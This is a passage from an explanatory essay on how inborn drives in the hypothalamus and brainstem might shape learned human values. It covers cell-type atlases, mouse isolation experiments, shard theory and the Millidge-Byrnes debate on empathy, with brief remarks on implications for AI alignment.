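Chen and Macosko think evolution has had to add new cell types for each new job in the steering subsystem, the mostly inborn regions that supply rewards and reflexes. Swallowing, for example, depends on a circuit in the medulla that activates dozens of head muscles in the right order. The circuit also has to adjust to breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. A circuit for itch or thirst needs different inputs, outputs and timing. Chen and Macosko compare these circuits to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles special rules such as tax codes.

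They express the difference as a power law:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^k

Here c is a constant and k sets how fast the number of types rises. To use made-up values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many types if k were 0.3, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2. Chen and Macosko say that k is well below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions, but they give no value for either in the text. They also compared large and small regions within the mouse brain, so their data don't show directly what happens when a region expands over evolutionary time.

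Chen and Macosko conclude that the steering subsystem works as an elaborate inborn reward function that determines what the rest of the brain cares about. This is a much stronger claim than the cell counts alone support, and each step of the inference needs checking.

The number of clusters depends heavily on how finely a program divides the cells and how researchers label them. Langlieb and colleagues counted 13 clusters of dopamine neurons, whereas Yao and colleagues counted 67. But Langlieb's team counted more clusters of neurons that release acetylcholine, 102 compared with 48. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. They also found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more than clusters in the cortex do, so a stricter rule for separating clusters might merge more of those outside the cortex.

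The general pattern holds up fairly well against this objection. The last three rows of the table hold 74 per cent of neuronal subclasses and the same share of neuronal clusters. Their share falls to just over half only at the level of classes, where the few but very different neurons of the cortex and striatum count for more. A single cortical area contains more clusters than many of the small nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But neighbouring cortical areas share most of their types, while neighbouring nuclei often have different ones, as Chen and Macosko's idea about copying would predict.

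The inference from many cell types to a complex reward function is much weaker. Swallowing is a reflex, and an animal could have hundreds of intricate reflexes but very few rewards. Chen and Macosko's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that developed superhuman strategies from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. But they argue that an animal can't learn from dying, so it needs many intermediate rewards, such as relief from hunger, pain or loneliness. That is a good argument for several rewards, but it doesn't show how many of the thousands of clusters supply them.

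One of Yao and colleagues' results does connect cell types with motivation. They found 26 clusters with a marked imbalance between male and female mice, mostly in parts of the pallidum, amygdala, hypothalamus and hindbrain. Males and females swallow and breathe in much the same way, so these cells probably have more to do with mating or parenting. But these clusters are a tiny share of the total, and some of the cells may control the movements of mating without affecting the desire for it.

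The two atlas teams also disagree about how the difference evolved. Chen and Macosko think that learning regions have kept similar numbers of cell types, while even an ancient region such as the midbrain keeps gaining new ones. Yao and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse, that cell types in the deep regions, which serve survival, have changed little, while those in the cortex and other upper regions have diversified faster. Neither atlas can settle this, because each covers a single species. There is little comparable evidence from primates. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers 18 brain regions but samples only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem. For insects, *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (2026) describes purpose-built circuits for motivated behaviour in the fly, made from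 similarly complex sets of cell types.

Chen and Macosko's paper is not independent support for Byrnes. They thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing, and he uses the same "business logic" comparison in his essay *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. The Asterisk essay that favours Byrnes's theory also cites the first atlas as evidence, so the three sources partly repeat one argument. The cell counts are more useful as independent evidence, because two teams using different methods found the same broad pattern.

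The counts are also weaker evidence against evolved modularity than they may seem. An atlas lists the parts of a brain but leaves out most of the wiring, and the same few parts can make very different machines. An evolutionary psychologist could therefore still hold that the cortex contains inborn circuits for detecting cheats or choosing mates, and that these circuits differ mainly in their connections. But development would need some way to wire each circuit correctly, which would be easier if the cells already expressed different genes, and the cortex has fewer of these differences.

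Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human wishes partly because they lack anything as elaborate as the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals, which keep one another in check. Developers instead usually train a large model first and then adjust it to match people's ratings of its answers. But Chen and Macosko also describe how processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media exploit inborn human drives, so a rich reward function does not always prevent bad outcomes.

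### Hunger, thirst and flight

To learn what a type of cell does, researchers need to change its activity. The best-known cases concern the body's needs. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work on two groups of neurons in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, one that controls hunger and one that controls fullness. Researchers can recognise each group by a gene it uses. Separate groups nearby control drinking. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, whose laboratory ran the study, compares these pairs to a counter that tracks how much an animal still needs.

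Researchers keep finding cell types with this kind of role. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) identified neurons in another part of the mouse hypothalamus that reduce feeding through their connections to the brainstem. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice gained weight. Chen and Macosko write that stimulating other specific groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe.

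These neurons are good candidates for part of the reward function, because food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. But increased eating alone doesn't show that the cells affect value. A stimulated mouse might eat because food has become more rewarding, because hunger is unpleasant and eating ends it, or because the cells drive chewing and swallowing directly.

The distinction matters when a mouse flees from a dark shape growing overhead. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, can detect the threat before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The mouse doesn't need to estimate how bad hawks are in order to run, and learning this by being caught would be dangerous. The same detector might also send a training signal, so that the mouse later avoids the place where it saw the shape. Running is evidence only of the reflex, so an experimenter would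 have to see where the mouse chose to go afterwards to find out whether the shape was also aversive.

### The need for company in mice

To study loneliness, Liu and colleagues took adult female mice that had lived with their siblings, kept each alone for up to five days, and then put two together for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with the other. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Isolation did not make the mice more anxious or more interested in objects, so it had not just made them restless.

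All six strains of mouse showed this rebound, but its strength varied from weak to very strong. The strain with the strongest rebound is normally blind, but blindness doesn't explain its unusual need for contact, because mice of that strain with restored vision had the same rebound. The difference must come from something else in their genes.

The researchers then recorded single neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Some, the "isolation neurons", were active while the mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as a companion arrived. Others did the reverse. Neither group became active when the researchers restrained a mouse or deprived it of food. The isolation neurons were more active in mice with a stronger rebound. Each group also matched a cluster in an earlier cell atlas of the region, so here the clusters do seem to correspond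 to cells with different functions.

To test what the neurons cause, Liu and colleagues switched them on or off with light:

| Neurons | When the researchers changed their activity | Effect on contact with other mice |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons switched on | While the mouse was living in a group | More contact |
| Isolation neurons switched on | Before a meeting | More contact afterwards, increasing with the length of stimulation |
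| Isolation neurons switched off | After isolation | Less contact |
| Reunion neurons switched on | After isolation | Less contact |
| Reunion neurons switched on | While the mouse was living in a group | No clear change |
| Reunion neurons switched off | During a reunion | No clear increase |

In the experiment in the second row, the light was already off when the mice met, so the stimulation can't have driven the social movements directly. It must have left the stimulated mouse in a lasting state, much as a missed meal does.

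The last row shows a gap in the evidence. If reunion neurons produce social satisfaction, switching them off should have kept the mice seeking contact for longer, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have switched off only some of these neurons, or that the brain has other ways to detect when social contact has been sufficient. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

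When the mice could choose between two chambers, they avoided the one where the researchers switched on their isolation neurons and preferred the one where their reunion neurons were switched on. This is much better evidence about value than contact alone, because walking to a different chamber isn't part of any social reflex. Mice appear to find being alone unpleasant and reunion pleasant.

The unpleasantness and the other effects of isolation depend on different connections. When the researchers stimulated only the fibres from the isolation neurons to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states, the mice avoided the place but did not eat less or socialise more. When they stimulated the fibres to the arcuate nucleus, the mice ate less but did not avoid the place. A single drive can therefore have separate outputs, only some of which act like a reward or punishment.

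The reunion neurons may also influence the dopamine system. They send many fibres to the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain, and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose when isolated mice met a companion. This is roughly the wiring we would expect if the hypothalamus supplied a reward for company and dopamine neurons used it for learning. Liu and colleagues presume that the reunion neurons contribute to the rise but didn't demonstrate it. They also didn't study how something neutral, such as a tone, might gain value by predicting a companion.

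### What the circuit detects

A drive for company depends on detecting whether company is present, and these mice did so mainly by touch. When the researchers separated siblings with a perforated divider, the mice could still hear and smell each other, but their rebound was as strong as after complete isolation. Mice that lacked the usual sense for pheromones behaved normally. Isolated mice given a drug that dulled their sense of touch took longer to satisfy their need for company when reunited.

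Liu and colleagues then offered isolated mice soft cloth as a substitute for company. In the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Harlow had found that infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a surrogate made of soft cloth in preference to one made of wire. The mice could choose between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. After a day alone, mice of the most sensitive strain preferred the cloth, which they had not done while living in a group. After 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, but not the bare one, they sought less contact with other mice. The cloth also quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons, although the recording covered only 42 neurons in all.

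The inborn part of this drive may therefore be quite crude. The hypothalamus doesn't have to represent a sister or a friend if gentle touch usually means that one is there. The result may not hold even for all mice, since isolated mice of a less sensitive strain in the same experiment did not prefer the cloth. Human children want the company of people who never touch them, so touch can't fully explain their desire for company.

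None of this proves that the response to isolation is inborn. All the mice were adults that had grown up with siblings, so they could have learned that companions bring warmth and safety. But a mostly learned circuit is unlikely, because the cells have a consistent position and genetic identity, and stimulating them had the same effects in two strains. Testing the same neurons in mice raised without companions would be a more direct check.

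A second study makes it harder to assign functions to particular cells. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* describes preoptic neurons that become active when isolated females meet another female. Stimulating these neurons in group-housed mice increased social investigation, while stimulating Liu and colleagues' reunion neurons did not. The two teams probably studied different mixtures of cells, because Liu and colleagues targeted inhibitory neurons in one small nucleus.

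The effects also depended on how the neurons were disabled. In the second study, temporarily silencing them reduced investigation, calls and mounting, but killing them reduced only mounting. Perhaps other cells took over after the first group died, or perhaps the two methods affected different numbers of neurons. Either way, it is too early to conclude that one group of cells is indispensable for a mouse to want company.

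### Despair and shame in people

A mouse that avoids a chamber can't describe what it feels, but a few human patients have described their feelings after surgeons placed electrodes deep in their brains to treat or investigate illness. Chen and Macosko collect reports of patients who experienced despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu in connection with stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. Shame is the most interesting for the question of values, because it seems to require a sense of one's standing with other people.

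Each of these case studies covers one patient or very few, and the patients were ill. An electrode also affects far more tissue than a beam of light aimed at one genetically marked type of cell, and its current can activate fibres that pass through the area on their way to or from the cortex. So the reports show that stimulation in these places can bring on a complex feeling, but the circuits that produce the feeling could be somewhere else. The reports don't show that the human hypothalamus has a cell type for shame.

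Electrical stimulation of certain sites below the cortex can make an animal attack, flee, explore or call as if it had lost its mother. The animal will work to turn some of this stimulation on and some of it off. From these results, Jaak Panksepp concluded that mammals inherit seven emotional systems, and that other mammals have feelings related to ours when these systems are active.

Lisa Feldman Barrett accepts that animals have inborn circuits for actions such as freezing and fleeing, but doesn't regard those circuits as emotions. A frightened person may run, keep still, shout or laugh, and Barrett argues that no single pattern in the brain or body occurs in every case of fear. On her account, the brain continually registers whether the body feels pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated, and people turn these general feelings into fear, shame or pride by interpreting them with concepts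 learned from others.

The mouse experiments favour Panksepp on one point. If a general sense of distress were the only inborn ingredient, the isolation neurons should have responded to restraint and hunger as well as to being alone. Mammals seem to have at least one specifically social need, which is the kind Panksepp's system for panic and grief was meant to explain. But Barrett's theory doesn't rule out specific bodily or social needs. Barrett denies that having such a need is the same as feeling lonely, and a mouse's choice of chamber can't show whether she is right. Liu and colleagues put the word "loneliness" in quotation marks when they introduce it.

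Shame is harder for both sides to explain. It isn't one of Panksepp's seven systems, so he would have to explain it as a combination of them or as something that learning adds. Barrett could say that the current caused an unpleasant bodily state, which the patient called shame because that concept seemed to fit. To test this, researchers could stimulate the same site several times after conversations about very different subjects, without telling the patient when. If the patient reported shame after discussing an embarrassing mistake but fear after discussing an operation, Barrett's explanation would look better. Reports of shame every time would favour a more specific circuit, at least in that patient.

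An account of how brains learn values can leave part of this dispute open. A prediction-error rule needs something that counts as reward or punishment, and an unpleasant state that ends when a companion arrives would be enough, whether or not it should be called an emotion. The dispute matters more to Sarma and Hay, who took the mammalian part of their proposed starting point for AI from Panksepp. The stimulation experiments give them good reason to include a need for company, but much less reason to include all seven emotions as Panksepp described them.

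Stimulation also bypasses whatever normally sets off a feeling. Shame usually begins with a thought, such as the six-year-old's realisation that her friend has seen her cheat at a game. The electrode experiments don't show how such a thought could reach the hypothalamus in a form it can respond to.

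## Arguments about how inborn drives could attach to learned concepts

The six-year-old's shame at being caught cheating depends on things she has learned, such as what counts as cheating and what her friend is likely to think. Byrnes believes the bad feeling comes largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no such concepts. Nobody has yet traced the path from a thought like hers to the feeling, so researchers mostly argue about which connections genes could build.

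### Why genes can't wire a drive directly to a concept

In 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued that genes can't make people afraid of death by connecting the concept of death to fear. His argument has three premises:

1. Most of the cortex learns from scratch, so nobody has a concept of death until experience supplies one.
2. Experience and chance determine which neurons carry the concept, so different people use different neurons.
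3. A circuit that answers thoughts of death with fear needs a connection from those particular neurons.

Genes can't specify a connection between an inborn drive and the neurons that represent a learned concept, because experience determines which neurons those will be. Turner points out that a programmer who wants a machine to value trees has the same problem, because the machine hasn't yet learned what a tree is.

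The conclusion covers only direct connections. Genes shape the learning rule, the rough wiring and the rewards, so they influence every concept a person forms, and natural selection can favour people who end up afraid of dying. Genes can also connect circuits to the senses, because the fibres from the eye arrive at a predictable place. Turner therefore accepts that people could have an inborn detector for cute faces that takes input from the eye and triggers a reward. He doubts that any inborn circuit responds to the thought of one's family, the temptation to betray a partner or the suspicion that someone is running a scam. This poses a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, who propose an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats, among others.

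The second premise is open to challenge because face patches form in much the same position in almost everyone, so genes might connect a circuit to the place where the right concept usually forms. Turner replies that people born blind have very different functional areas from sighted people. A circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others. But Turner overstates the difference, because much of the cortex's usual layout survives blindness from birth.

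Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) starts from the same problem, and an earlier forum version of the paper defends the premise better by comparing two pieces of gossip. Jun might tell you that Xiu thinks you're cute, or that Fang does. You could react very differently to the two, although both thoughts use the same kinds of information and presumably the same regions of cortex. A patch of cortex a few millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so connecting a circuit to the right patch would not be enough to single out the right thought.

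Turner puts the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting thoughts of this kind at about 3 per cent, after briefly raising it to 8. That seems too low, because the argument relies on nobody having thought of a workable method. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) reports a proof of concept in artificial networks. Its system can learn from any type of input, yet a high-level concept specified in advance can still be detected in a freshly trained network. The paper applies this idea to the human desire for social acceptance. That desire might come from hunger, if small children notice that certain social cues go with being fed, or it might be as innate as imprinting in birds. The demonstration makes an innate desire more credible but does not show that brains use the same method.

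Imprinting also suggests that an inborn drive could attach to a learned concept indirectly. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and soon recognises her in particular. Cannell thinks evolution has solved the problem this way many times. On his account, an inborn circuit detects something simple that goes with the right concept during a critical period, and the learned concept then gradually takes over from the circuit. The circuit can be crude because it only has to distinguish the mother from whatever else is around at that age. Because it is crude, it can also fail, as when a duckling attaches itself to a person.

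### Shard theory and the number of inborn rewards

Turner and Quintin Pope used the inaccessibility argument in *shard theory*, their account of how people acquire values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. When a toddler drinks juice, the sugar produces an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity led to the drink. Later, the sight of a juice pouch activates the resulting shard, which favours plans that end in juice. Other shards may favour other plans, and the competition between them determines the child's decision. Turner and Pope think most shards pursue goals only in the limited sense that a thermostat does.

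On this theory, the six-year-old's wish for approval could begin with games and snacks and later influence her even when she expects neither. Turner and Pope conclude that human values are a large collection of such learned influences, which grow out of fairly crude inborn rewards.

The inaccessibility argument supports calling inborn reward circuitry "crude" only in a narrow sense. Inborn circuits may be limited to simple signs, such as a sweet taste or a particular sound, but a brain could have hundreds of them. Turner himself allows for evolved nudges towards friendship and away from disgusting things. Byrnes's ideas helped to inspire shard theory, but he says he wouldn't have called the reward circuitry crude. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) quotes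 him as calling the circuits behind human motivation "relatively simple", which makes sense given that comparison.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Pope and Turner use "values" for what Byrnes would call desires, such as liking one brand of chocolate or one particular river. Nobody thinks there is a gene for liking the Charles River, but genes can affect a person's taste for landscape, and an experience such as a first kiss on the riverbank can make them fond of that particular river.

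Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, and the learner improves by reducing it. His proposal is broader than the claim that people have many inborn rewards, because a cost function can also train part of the cortex to recognise something that is neither good nor bad. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have paid much less attention to the signals that specify what a network should learn.

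One of his examples, a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, shows how a simple signal can lead to an abstract skill. The model has an inborn detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the model can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn where someone is looking. A child who can follow a parent's gaze can attend to the same things as the parent and learn by imitation. The genes would need to supply the first detector and an interest in faces, but not a concept of attention.

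### From a tickle to a joke

Byrnes's answer to Turner's problem is that the brain searches for the right concept during life. He proposes a large set of small predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps, start crying or flee. Afterwards, the brain corrects the assessor by an error:

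error = reaction that occurred − reaction predicted

Inputs become stronger if they helped the prediction, and the others weaken. This is close to the rule for learning values, except that the assessor predicts a bodily reaction instead of reward. One assessor does predict something like reward, namely how good or bad a thought is overall.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. On his account, a circuit in the hypothalamus produces laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but has no other reason to think it is in trouble. According to Asterisk, researchers have found such circuits by tickling rats. A baby whose father tickles her meets both conditions, so she laughs. Some of the neurons active just before she laughs respond to her father's wiggling fingers, and the laughter assessor strengthens its connections from those neurons. Soon she laughs when she sees the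 wiggling fingers from across the room.

The same process can repeat with more abstract material. Over the years the child meets other mixtures of safety and slight danger, such as being chased by a cousin, being teased or almost getting caught in a prank, and the assessor can draw on concepts that she didn't have before. Eventually she laughs at a story about a pompous headmaster who sits on a cake, where the only danger is to his dignity. The hypothalamus has no concept of a headmaster. It receives a signal from a predictable location that a laugh is due, which satisfies Turner's third premise without giving the genes any way to locate the concept.

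According to Byrnes, the assessor doesn't unlearn all this, even though nobody tickles the girl during the story, because the steering subsystem often acts on the prediction and makes her laugh, so the prediction comes true. The steering subsystem must sometimes overrule the assessor, however, because an assessor whose predictions always came true this way could never correct a mistake.

The assessor also has to learn from the right thoughts. If someone is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor, the concert should not become frightening. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem's spider detector turns the eyes towards the spider and also forces the cortex to attend to it, so the daydream is gone by the time the assessor learns. In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic objected that a spider landing on an old exercise bike doesn't make people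 afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes thinks one such event does leave a trace, but one too weak to notice unless the same bike, basement and lighting recur together, or spiders keep appearing on bikes. This could be tested, because measurements of sweating or pupil size might detect a reaction too faint to feel.

There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. They could all learn by the same rule but differ in the reactions they predict and in the inborn triggers for those reactions. An evolutionary psychologist could reasonably call the trigger, the assessor and the laugh together an evolved mechanism for play. Byrnes would mainly object to placing the inborn part in the cortex.

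Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from validated. He thinks a proper test would require large brain-mapping projects and take years. The evidence from rats supports the claim that laughter has an inborn trigger, but it does little to show whether a predictor of laughter that starts with tickling can learn to respond to jokes.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory is a new version of the blank slate. He also thinks Turner's argument proves too much. Genes build hearts, spines and immune systems without a finished copy as a guide, so he sees no reason why they couldn't build a fear of death the same way, through a process too complicated for anyone to follow.

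Turner doesn't deny that natural selection could favour a fear of death, but he asks how development could produce one. The comparison with the heart fails on this question. A heart's cells find their places by responding to chemical signals and to their neighbours, in much the same way in every embryo. But a neuron that will help to represent death becomes different from the one next to it partly because of what the person hears, sees and reads. Miller mentions jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that help them detect predators behind them. This adaptation helps them survive by working through the senses, which is where Turner expects to find such adaptations.

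Miller's main evidence is that human values are heritable. Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variation that goes with genetic differences ÷ all the variation in a population

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits that drew on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home usually had very little effect. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and studies have found some heritability for religiosity, sexual jealousy, moral intuitions and vegetarianism.

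These figures rule out the idea that experience alone makes people's values differ, but they don't show that any value is hard-coded. Turner points out that mathematical skill is heritable too, although ancestral hunter-gatherers were under little pressure to be good at algebra. Genes may give some people better settings for learning in the regions that usually end up handling mathematics, or slightly different local wiring. He expects similar explanations for heritable values. Pope had guessed that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, so the numbers didn't surprise him. He adds that breeders' success in domesticating foxes suggests that inborn rewards vary a good deal within a species.

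Miller also argues that shard theory gets the timing of genetic influence wrong. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and that of helpful behaviour increases between ages two and seven.

Pope answers this well by pointing out that an artificial agent learning from rewards acts at random at first, and its reward function influences its behaviour more as training goes on. Byrnes makes the same point with a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing but who doesn't encounter such politics in childhood. She can't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments, which she probably will have heard by adulthood. Byrnes admits he has no idea what kind of reward function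 would have this effect. He adds that inborn rewards can also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

Miller also cites heritable differences in the wiring of the cortex. These differences are compatible with learning from scratch, because Byrnes's definition of it allows for an inborn wiring plan.

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is explained by genes, so it misses what everyone has in common. If every human had exactly the same inborn fear of death, the heritability of that fear would be zero. Most twin studies also stay within one culture, so they can't show how much a different culture would change everybody's values. Heritability is therefore a poor way to judge whether people have a few inborn rewards or hundreds.

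Miller's point about the word "learned" is stronger. Cosmides and Tooby argue that genes can leave out information that the environment reliably supplies. Lungs need air to grow properly, but nobody says lungs learn their structure from air. Miller thinks that calling jealousy learned has discouraged researchers from asking what it is for, and so from noticing that sexual jealousy differs from jealousy over attention or resources. Researchers can accept the inaccessibility argument and still ask such questions.

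### Whether empathy comes free

Most people dislike seeing a friend in pain, and many psychologists assume that evolution built this response because it helped our ancestors cooperate. Beren Millidge, who works on AI and neuroscience, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the basic form of this response needs no special mechanism.

A brain can't experience the reward for every situation in advance, so it has to learn a predictor that generalises from the situations it has met. The cortex also learns to describe the world compactly. Keeping completely separate concepts of pain for oneself and for others would be wasteful, so "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" should have similar descriptions. A predictor that has learned to treat the first as bad will then treat the second as somewhat bad, even if the animal's inborn rewards are entirely selfish.

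Millidge's theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble us, and people do empathise more with their own group and with closely related species. It also predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals. Rats, for example, will stop pressing a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. Both findings fit Millidge's account, but an evolved mechanism for helping relatives and allies would probably produce them too.

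Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a predictor which makes this mistake will soon correct it. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who love one and hate the other don't confuse their feelings about them. A brain that can learn this distinction can also learn to distinguish eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, because that difference is just as obvious: only eating involves chewing or relieves hunger.

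To illustrate the dispute, suppose a child's predictor has two features, "chocolate is eaten" and "it is me", each with a weight that starts at 0. The predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features that are present. Eating chocolate brings a reward of 10, and watching a friend eat it brings 0. After each event, the predictor adds half the prediction error to the weight of every feature that was present.

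| Event | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Error | Weight of "chocolate is eaten" afterwards | Weight of "it is me" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child eats chocolate | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A friend eats chocolate | 5 | 0 | −5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| The child eats chocolate | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| A friend eats chocolate | 3.75 | 0 | −3.75 | 1.875 | 6.25 |
| The child eats chocolate | 8.125 | 10 | 1.875 | 2.8125 | 7.1875 |

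A child who only ever ate alone would keep the weights 5 and 5, because they predict her own reward perfectly. When she first saw a friend with chocolate, she would feel a pleasure of 5 on the friend's behalf, which is Millidge's free empathy. If she experiences both kinds of event, the weights move towards 0 and 10. Starting from 5 and 5, after ten more pairs of events like those in the second and third rows, the friend's chocolate predicts a reward of about 0.3.

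The example is too simple in one way, because a weight of 10 on "it is me" would predict as much pleasure as eating chocolate whenever the child did anything. A realistic predictor would need a third feature for the combination "I am eating chocolate", which would end up with all the weight. The predictor would still predict no pleasure for the child when her friend ate chocolate.

Millidge accepted part of an earlier version of this objection. He thinks people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become hardened to suffering they see often. He suggests that where empathy persists, other circuits use the signal. One might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, then supply a real reward or punishment.

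That reply is plausible, but it gives up much of the original claim, because lasting empathy doesn't arise automatically if a separate circuit has to reward a child for her friend's pleasure. Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also agrees that thoughts about one's own happiness and about another person's will always share some neurons, and he thinks evolution may have used that overlap. Neither man now seems to believe that generalisation alone explains adult kindness.

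Flinching supports Millidge's view better. Many adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, even though watching has never hurt them. Byrnes explains that a needless flinch does almost no harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow 2 per cent of the time, tensing the stomach at every flash is worthwhile, so the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms. If a rat that goes hungry to spare another is making a mistake, that mistake harms the rat much more than a needless flinch would, and ordinary learning should remove it quickly.

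Another possibility is that kindness benefits the person who is kind. Children depend on other people, so someone else's good mood often predicts something good for the child. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, Matthew Barnett argued that people in well-run societies learn that hurting others is rarely in their own interest, and then come to regard it as morally wrong. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is usually wise too, but nobody feels guilty about losing their place in a book. He thinks people have an inborn drive to adopt the norms of those they admire, whatever those norms are. Barnett agreed that people moralise only some useful habits, and suggested that they moralise the ones they are taught to see in moral terms, perhaps because moral commitments make a person easier to trust. Using rewards to train people to feel empathy would more directly test what learning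 can do.

Millidge and Byrnes also draw different lessons for AI. Millidge hopes that a machine with a learned reward predictor might care about people to some extent if it described their experiences in much the same way as its own, and that developers could then strengthen the effect. Byrnes thinks the effect would disappear as the machine learned, unless somebody built in whatever preserves it in humans.

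### A circuit for approval

Byrnes suggests that the friend's pleasure continues to matter because the brain stops learning at the right moment. In the example, if the learning rate drops to 0 whenever the friend is the one eating, the weights stay at 5 and 5. For this to work, the brainstem needs a rough way to tell when a thought is about somebody else.

He suggests that inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch switch on a signal that means, roughly, "another person". In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he explains how such a signal could give the steering subsystem information about someone else's feelings:

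1. The girl learns a concept of pleasure from her own bodily feelings, and she learns that pleasure goes with smiling.
2. While she attends to her own body, a thought assessor learns that this concept predicts the inborn pleasure signal.
3. When she looks at her friend, the "another person" signal briefly draws her attention away from her own body. Her concept of pleasure is now free to respond to what she sees, and the friend's smile activates it.
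4. The assessor reports pleasure. Its learning rate is 0 at that moment, so it doesn't correct itself when no pleasure of her own follows.

The steering subsystem now has two signals, one for another person and one for pleasure, and together they mean that someone else seems pleased. Byrnes proposes that this produces a reward that also depends on the relationship. Roughly:

reward ≈ friend or enemy × how much is at stake × how pleased the other person seems

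The first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. To use made-up numbers, if an encounter has a stake of 2 and the other person's pleasure is 3, the product is 6 for a friend and −6 for an enemy. The same circuit would produce both compassion and spite. The stakes depend on bodily arousal, so a boss's displeasure can matter more than a neighbour's even if someone likes them equally.

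This might also explain why the girl wants approval. Eye contact is one of the strongest signs that another person is present, and people who make it are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit would therefore be most active when the friend's pleasure or displeasure concerns the girl. She would learn to want the friend to feel good about her, beyond wanting the friend to feel good in general, and this would not require a separate drive for popularity. Byrnes's nine-year-old longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him, as expected if approval matters more when the stakes are higher.

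Under this scheme, the steering subsystem can respond to what another person seems to feel, because it has its own signals for pleasure, fear or arousal. It can't respond directly to what that person sees or believes, such as that there is a saxophone in the room. This limitation makes the scheme easier to test. If the girl's friend sees her cheat and doesn't mind, the girl should have no inborn reaction to the friend's knowledge alone, and any shame would have to come from what she has learned to expect.

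Byrnes is very confident about the basic problem and the predictors, but calls the specific circuits new and speculative. His confidence about the problem seems excessive, because it rests on the disputed claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch. His proposed circuits are also flexible enough to fit a lot of behaviour after the fact. For example, some people want admiration much more than they feel compassion, and Byrnes explains this by supposing that they react strongly to eye contact but only weakly to people in the distance. He infers that thrill-seekers should care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked whether they do.

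The most direct experiment Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is to find one of the inborn detectors for other members of the species, trace its outgoing connections and check each target for the "another person" signal. His best guess is that the signal is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found neurons that respond when a companion joins an isolated mouse. His theory also requires cells that respond when an animal only thinks of a companion.

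## Brain damage and scans in valuing oneself and others

A child who can eat the last biscuit or give it to her friend has to weigh her own enjoyment against her friend's. Brain scans can show whether people use the same parts of the brain to value both, and studies of people with brain damage can show whether those parts are necessary.

### A common currency

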